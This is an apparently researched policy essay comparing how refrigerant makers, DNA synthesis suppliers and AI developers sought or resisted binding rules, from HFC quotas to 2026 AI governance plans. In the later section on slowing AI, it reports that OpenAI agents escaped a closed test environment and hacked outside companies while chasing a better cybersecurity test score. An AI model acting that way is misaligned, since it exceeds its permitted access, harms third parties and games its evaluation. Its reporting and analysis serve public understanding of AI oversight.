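The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and imports by 2036. It won support from both parties partly because refrigerant makers in many states stood to gain. John Kennedy, a leading Republican sponsor, represented Louisiana, where Honeywell makes HFO-1234yf.

The EPA gave most of the allowances to companies for free, in proportion to their past production and imports. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of quota. One importer, IGas, sued over the agency's choice of years for measuring past sales. In June 2026, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that upheld how the agency had carried out the law (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

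U.S. law already limited HFCs, so companies wanted the Kigali Amendment mainly for access to foreign markets. In September 2022, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and nine other associations warned senators that staying out could close some of those markets to American manufacturers. The Chamber and the National Association of Manufacturers, another of the ten, had opposed the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate approved the amendment on September 21 by 69 votes to 27.

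Manufacturers objected when the Trump administration later delayed part of the HFC limit. In May 2026 the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years to stop buying new HFC systems. The agency expected the delay to save $976 million by 2050, but *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) notes that this estimate fully counted only the lower purchase price of the older equipment. Manufacturers said they had already converted their factories. HillPhoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration systems for grocers, had tripled its workforce at a plant in Georgia. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance, complained that the EPA was "rewarding the companies that did not invest" and helping foreign competitors sell old equipment. Solstice Advanced Materials, formerly Honeywell's refrigerant business, was willing to accept shorter extensions.

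In June three associations of contractors and distributors sued the EPA, arguing that the delay could raise HFC prices and strain supplies (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). The cap makes this plausible, because supermarkets that keep buying HFC systems will compete with everyone else for a shrinking supply of gas. In August industry groups asked the court to speed up the case, citing the harm to manufacturers that had invested (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). A lawsuit against a friendly administration is better evidence of a trade group's position than a letter of support. The manufacturers' objections fit Yandle's prediction that firms that have adapted to a rule will defend it.

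### DNA by mail order

A company that makes DNA to order receives a sequence from a customer, assembles the molecule and ships it. In 2002 researchers in New York State used a published sequence and commercially available DNA to build a working poliovirus. They did not need a sample of the virus, so controls on samples would not have stopped them.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what DNA suppliers did next. A few had begun comparing orders with lists of dangerous pathogens. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize smallpox virus, but defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the harmless related virus used as a vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a crime carrying at least 25 years in prison. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian*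 used an invented company name to have a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house.

That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. They wanted to help write rules that did not yet exist, partly because they feared another law like the one on smallpox. The consortium depended on volunteers and soon became inactive.

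In 2009 suppliers of synthetic DNA disagreed about how thorough the checks should be. A group of German companies wanted a human expert to identify the closest match to each suspicious sequence. Two larger competitors, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. This would be faster and cheaper but would miss more dangerous sequences. The two companies dropped the idea within months, after critics pointed out that many suppliers already checked more thoroughly.

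In November 2009 GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the five companies' share of world capacity at about 80 percent. Members compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match, verify the customer's identity and keep records for eight years.

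### Why careful suppliers wanted a law

Screening takes money and time. As the price of DNA fell, the cost of expert review became a larger share of each sale. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, add that a careful supplier may lose customers who want quick delivery and few questions.

Suppose two companies can each make a gene for $90 and sell it for $95, and screening an order costs $4. If only one company screens, it earns $1 per order and its rival earns $5. The rival could cut its price to $93 and still make money, but the company that screens would lose $1 on every sale if it matched that price. If a law requires both to screen, neither can charge less than $94 for long.

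Some suppliers are careless. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cites tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. It also quotes Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, as saying that most suppliers behave well but there are "some companies that are not good actors." The consortium has long asked for rules that would put suppliers on an equal footing. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that Twist and another company, Ginkgo, went further and endorsed particular bills.

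DNA suppliers were concerned about blame as well as undercutting. If someone used mail-order DNA in an attack, customers and governments would probably blame the whole industry, including companies that had screened every order. A law would reduce both risks.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that compulsory screening could entrench large suppliers, which can absorb the costs more easily. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points to several free screening programs that small companies can use. These reduce the cost of checking sequences, but small companies still need staff to investigate doubtful customers.

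### Who held back

It is hard to find suppliers that openly opposed compulsory screening, but for years the rules did not cover some parts of the industry. When the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, it left out makers of short, single-stranded DNA. Officials reasoned that short pieces were harder to turn into a pathogen and that the companies making them would find screening much harder. Both reasons were fair at the time, but most suppliers sold short pieces, so the guidance left out most suppliers.

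Even suppliers that screen have reason to resist enforcement if the standard is vague. Beal and Alexanian explain that a company may lose a legitimate customer if it refuses a borderline order, and may be fined if it fills the order and officials later disagree. In one exercise, an industry working group agreed on whether 76.4 percent of the test sequences were benign or potentially dangerous, disagreed about 5.1 percent, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify. Suppliers have therefore asked governments for detailed lists of dangerous sequences for almost as long as they have been screening. Beal and Alexanian instead want industry to lead the drafting and put disputed sequences in a separate category, where regulators would not punish anyone. That would make the rule easier to enforce, but it would also let suppliers help decide which of their sales could be punished.

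### The rules in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. Scientists with federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Violations can cost a researcher's institution its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

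The policy reduces undercutting but doesn't end it, because a company that sells only to private customers can still skip the checks. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the biologist Kevin Esvelt pointed out another weakness: an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together.

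Two bills in Congress would cover private buyers too. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026, and the other has been in a House committee since August. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring every supplier in the European Union to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins do not expect adoption before 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024.

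### Profit from a substitute and protection from undercutting

HFO producers and careful DNA suppliers both sought a binding limit, but they stood to gain in different ways. A cap on HFCs creates customers for HFOs, and each further cut creates more. A screening law removes the disadvantage that careful DNA suppliers face when competitors don't screen, but it gives them no new product to sell. Once every competitor has to screen, a stricter standard only adds to their costs.

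Their requests reflected this difference. Refrigerant companies wanted a predictable schedule of cuts, and Solstice urged the EPA to preserve its deadlines as far as possible. DNA companies wanted a law that covered every seller, clearly listed dangerous sequences, and protected sellers that complied. Refrigerant companies got their law four years after the Kigali Amendment, while DNA suppliers were still waiting for theirs 17 years after founding their consortium. State rules had made a national HFC law attractive even to companies without a patent. DNA suppliers faced less such pressure, and no government had compiled the detailed list that a strict law would need.

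Officials should therefore be cautious about different parts of each industry's advice. An HFO producer has reason to understate what a faster phase-down would cost its customers. A DNA supplier that already screens gives fairly reliable advice on which competitors a law should cover, but less reliable advice on whether its own screening is strict enough.

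## AI developers and chip makers face the first binding rules, 2023 to 2026

AI developers asked for a binding limit much sooner than DNA suppliers, which had been screening orders for years before any of them backed a particular bill. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and withdraw the license of any company that broke its safety rules. Six days later, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, modeled on the IAEA, to inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit how much capability grew each year.

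No government had yet written a rule for such models. Over the next three years the European Union, California and New York each wrote one, and the companies had to respond to actual legal text.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the same month as the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which lawmakers were then rewriting to cover systems like ChatGPT. He withdrew the remark within days. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022, arguing that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves "high risk", a category with heavy duties. OpenAI could support licenses and resist these duties without contradiction, because licenses would have applied to more powerful future models and the AI Act to products already on sale, but this meant it was resisting the limit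 that would apply first while seeking one that would not yet affect it.

European developers resisted too. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany lobbied their governments, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct for the underlying models, with no penalties at first. National governments were reluctant to put duties on frontier developers from the outset, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules.

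The final law of 2024 sorts models by the amount of computation used to train them. Above 10^23 operations, a developer has to document the model and adopt a copyright policy. Above 10^25, a hundred times as much, it also has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European AI Office can impose these heavier duties on the developer of a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough. A developer that meets its duties may train a model of any size.

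The act describes the four heavier duties only broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went well beyond the law. The companies objected most to outside evaluation of their models. The final code requires it unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts. Signing is weak evidence of support for the law, since a company that refuses has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

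### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went further than the European law. It would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely.

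The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Because a model had to exceed both thresholds, the limit would have weakened as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could have performed twice as many operations before the law applied. State officials could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but not the $100 million, except for inflation.

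Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to check whether customers were buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill defined these clusters as capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle risks to national security and that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was nearly true, since the letter mainly objected to a state enforcing the rules. Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Google and Meta sent letters of concern.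 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, campaigned against the bill. In *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, called the requirements premature and asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto.

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic told a committee chair that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it requested and might if they made only some (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted companies to publish safety plans but decide for themselves what went into them. Under its proposal, the state could punish a company for lying about its plan or failing to have one, but would otherwise have to wait until harm occurred, unless a catastrophe was imminent. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic also wanted to remove a proposed new regulator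 and the checks on cloud customers, and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

Legislators removed the regulator from the bill, narrowed enforcement before harm and tied liability to the quality of the plan. They kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company wanted. In its second letter (2024), Anthropic, which had co-written part of the bill, said that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was not certain. It did not ask Newsom to sign.

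Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

### What the enacted laws left out

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The table compares the vetoed bill with the final versions of the two laws and gives the main companies' positions.

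| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations, from developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut down fully | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | Optional | Optional |
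| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Opposed, wanted federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Welcomed the final law, still wanted a federal one |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified approval | Endorsed | Criticized an early version as too broad, supported the final one |
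| Google and Meta | Raised concerns in letters | Trade groups they belong to opposed it | Trade groups they belong to opposed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

The provisions that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model all disappeared. CSIS reports that the full shutdown requirement, one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, appears in none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An early version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the act later lost all three provisions.

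Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain these changes, because he had complained that SB 1047 covered too few models, and SB 53, with its revenue test, covers fewer. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covers about six times as many models on that list. These are rough outside estimates, and some developers have published plans under SB 53 regardless of where their models fall. Still, a company could endorse a 10^26 threshold without expecting it to cover many of its products.

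SB 53 looks much like the bill Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Companies write their own safety plans, the state mainly checks whether they are honest about them, no new regulator oversees them, and they have 15 days to report most incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill in September, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. But SB 53 left out shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Without it, a company with a weak plan faces little risk of a penalty under SB 53 as long as it describes the plan honestly.

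The companies probably caused much of the softening, but not all of it. CSIS attributes the loss of outside evaluation to industry opposition. But after his veto, Newsom also commissioned an expert report that emphasized transparency, and legislators knew he had already rejected a stricter bill. Illinois has since made outside audits compulsory, under a law passed in 2026.

### Preemption and election money

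Most large AI developers said they preferred one national law to fifty state ones. Refrigerant companies had the same preference and accepted a strict federal law on HFCs partly to escape state rules. But AI developers had a chance of getting a federal law that canceled the state rules and replaced them with very little, which would have suited them better. In the support condition, state laws raise p, the chance of a domestic rule, and preemption without a substitute would lower it again.

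In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily share their models with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. That spring, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Amodei argued against the moratorium in The New York Times, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump tried to discourage state regulation by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and by threatening to withhold some federal funds from states.

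By 2026, preemption bills offered more federal oversight in return for overriding state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would override certain state laws and require frontier developers to report to the government and hire outside auditors (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*).

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law the same month. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. OpenAI would have Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the plan, warns that developers could face no working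 rules between the end of the state laws and the start of federal testing. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but the federal tests meant to replace them depend on methods and staff that do not exist yet.

Anthropic (2026) set stricter conditions in a framework it released eight days after OpenAI's. It argued that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it argued, preemption should cover only the functions Congress has taken over, and companies that obey the federal law should remain open to lawsuits under state law. This position is risky for a developer because it would leave Anthropic exposed to state courts as well as a federal regulator.

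Election spending shows a similar split. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that supports light national regulation of AI and opposes most state regulation. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, nearly ten times what business groups spent on their 1997 advertising campaign against Kyoto, not adjusted for inflation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Brockman had signed the 2023 proposal for an international authority to inspect OpenAI's work, but his donations are better evidence of what he wanted from legislators in 2025 than that earlier statement of principle. He gave as an individual, and OpenAI has said that it does not fund the group.

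Meta set up its own committees and planned to spend about $65 million, mostly on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Even so, companies that expected a limit to hurt them have seldom faced a competitor that was spending money to bring it about.

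### Nvidia and the control of chips

A testing rule takes up some of a developer's time but doesn't limit how many chips it can buy. A cap on computing power would directly reduce chip sales. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, has faced something close to such a cap since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Nvidia at first responded with chips just under the limits. It sold China the H800, a version of an existing chip that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. When the government tightened the rule in 2023, Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In April 2025 officials required a license for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. China had accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue the year before.

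Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had reduced American companies' market share and encouraged China to develop its own chips. DuPont had made a similar complaint about the American ban on CFC sprays, which left its European competitors free to keep selling them. Huang's argument is stronger if Chinese companies such as Huawei can soon make comparable chips in quantity, but Nvidia had an obvious reason to exaggerate how soon that would be.

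Huang had some success with the Trump administration. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in exchange for export licenses. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 percent share. Because Nvidia could pay for permission to sell these chips, the limits on them worked more like a tax. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling to China. Microsoft and Anthropic, both large buyers of chips, supported the bill, but Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

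Any international limit on computing power would require a way to locate chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to include location verification. Nvidia's chief security officer replied in August that its chips had no "kill switches" or "backdoors" and should never have them, because hackers could use them too. Location verification doesn't require a switch that disables the chip, so he was answering a more drastic proposal than Cotton's. But Chinese regulators had also just summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained such features. In December 2025 the company said it had developed software that lets customers see where their chips are. Installation is optional, so smugglers can avoid it. Like other voluntary measures, the software may also make a compulsory rule seem less necessary.

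Anthropic has taken the opposite side on export controls. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits the controls with much of America's lead in AI and asks for tighter ones, coordinated with allies, on both chips and the machines that make them. This position does Anthropic little harm, since the controls mainly hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. The theory of raising rivals' costs fits this position better than any other Anthropic has taken. But Amodei took some commercial risk when he publicly compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, two months after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

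### Three plans in the summer of 2026

By 2026 the threat of a domestic rule had become much more concrete. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider reviewing models before release. The White House's order in early June made such reviews voluntary. But on June 12 the government barred foreigners from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, and Anthropic briefly had to withdraw both. OpenAI agreed to release its next model first to partners the government had approved.

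The heads of all three leading developers published plans for regulation between early June and mid-July. Fear of improvised controls gave them a reason to want written rules, much as fear of an American law had moved DuPont in 1986. That fear cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their plans before the June 12 order. Amodei says the risks had become clear enough to regulate, and his record partly supports this. In his 2024 letter to Newsom, he opposed detailed rules for the time being but thought they might make sense in as little as two or three years. He asked for them 22 months later.

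Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all want outside testing of the most capable models before release, national rules instead of a patchwork, and American leadership of any international body. They would exempt small companies and most ordinary uses of AI. At the G7 summit in June, where the three sat with heads of government, Amodei urged countries to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The article calls the companies' standards offer self-serving but recommends that governments accept it if the standards are compulsory and people outside the industry help write them.

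The plans differ most on what happens when a model fails its tests. Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe airplanes. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, so the company was asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models. Outside evaluators would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

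An agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. But Anthropic presents these powers as options and says governments could begin with something lighter. One version would make the agency go to court for each order, and another would let it act only on specified violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. These safeguards could protect a company from a politically motivated ban, though they could also delay a ban that was urgently needed.

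Hassabis prefers a body like FINRA, which is private, funded by American brokers and supervised by the government. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers voluntarily submit models to the body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models, including foreign ones and those with freely downloadable weights, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on its own tests, because a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

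Demis Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the proposed watchdog running before the end of the year, but he set no date for compulsory tests. Industry would provide most of the money and, at first, help design the tests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, Fortune (2026) reports, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". The plan may have appealed to them partly because a company could endorse it without accepting any immediate obligation.

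OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would give the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already evaluates models by agreement with their developers. Evaluation would become compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to make them and publish its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the rule would be weakest when developers were releasing models fastest. For example, if CAISI could complete ten evaluations a year and developers submitted twenty models, half of the models could be released without a finished evaluation.

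Axios describes all three executives as proposing bodies that can limit access to dangerous systems. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's blueprint, which specifically denies CAISI the power to block a release. Some people consider this an advantage. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, favors testing by a civilian agency partly because it would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime, which Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal, but its federal proposal omitted that bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

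Altman went somewhat further in a Financial Times article on July 1. He proposed an American-led forum that would set international standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow them, and he cited the IAEA as one precedent. Losing access to the best AI models could be a serious penalty, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. But Altman did not say what the standards would require. Compliance may also be hard to check. The IAEA can measure uranium and plutonium, but SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center.

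Critics of all three plans worry about regulatory capture, since the leading developers already employ the lawyers and security staff that certification would require. The exemptions reduce the burden on small companies, but Khan notes that a start-up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. She is more concerned about who designs the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measures of dangerous progress with the developers' help and partly from their data. A company with enough influence over those measures could weaken the rules without having much influence over the law.

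Only Anthropic's plan would, from the start, let a government block a release, and only if legislators choose the stronger of its options. Hassabis accepts a binding capability limit at some later date, while OpenAI accepts compulsory testing and disclosure in its blueprint. None of the three would cap the computing power used in training, and all set their main checkpoint at public release. A developer could therefore keep building more capable models and using them internally, including to speed up its own research. Anthropic would make developers report on the risks of internal use, and OpenAI would have outside assessors examine it periodically, but neither plan gives anyone a clear power to stop internal use. Altman changed his public position again within weeks, saying on July 29 that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI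 regulation* (2026).

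## Leading AI developers ask to slow down, July to December 2026

More than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. The next day, Altman backed legislation to slow it. Over the next five months, the heads of the leading developers publicly called for limits on their own work. They were slower to propose terms, and the terms Anthropic privately offered lawmakers were weaker than its public statements suggested.

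### The employees' letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

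A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Amodei (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later the letter had 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

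The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can say exactly how much this would speed up progress. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

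The letter therefore did not ask for a slowdown yet, and a company could endorse it without giving anything up. But governments would need such tools to verify any later limit, and Nvidia was already resisting one of them, mandatory location checks on chips.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

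He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

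Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei warned that parts of the second would be legally difficult without government support, since competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. He gave no figure for how fast progress should be, but suggested that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allowed.

Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He expected testing models before release to be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

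Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of capable ones. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce those risks.

### What his rivals endorsed

Three rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk gave the shortest endorsement, "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, and his endorsement did not commit his company to any of the steps. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

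Altman soon became more specific, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would have them too. ABC News also reports that he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but thought his company could act without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He was the only one of the three to commit to a specific measure, and OpenAI could withdraw from it at any time. As reported, none of the three endorsements included a speed limit, a starting date or a penalty.

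The companies had reason to fear harsher limits. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and with midterm elections 51 days away, other legislators thought cracking down would win votes. In terms of the support condition, Sanders's ban would be a very costly domestic rule, and public alarm was making such a rule more likely. Berkowitz suggests that publicly backing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

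The executives may still be sincere. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to go slower. DNA suppliers faced the same problem with screening. Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. It could still raise money privately, and by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion.

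### The White House accord

President Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, but on September 29 he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He ordered the federal government that same day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and the accord was named for it.

The accord is one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules. According to Basu, the message to the companies is to press ahead and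 police themselves.

The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to make its terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord could prove a step toward a binding limit if Congress later writes the audits into law, or it could help the companies avoid such a law if Congress decides the accord makes one unnecessary.

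The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report was new evidence against relying on self-policing. Outside evaluators might have given those warnings more weight, but under a voluntary accord the executives could have ignored the evaluators too.

### Anthropic's draft bill

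On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A draft law is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay by its chief executive, especially when the company did not expect the public to read the draft.

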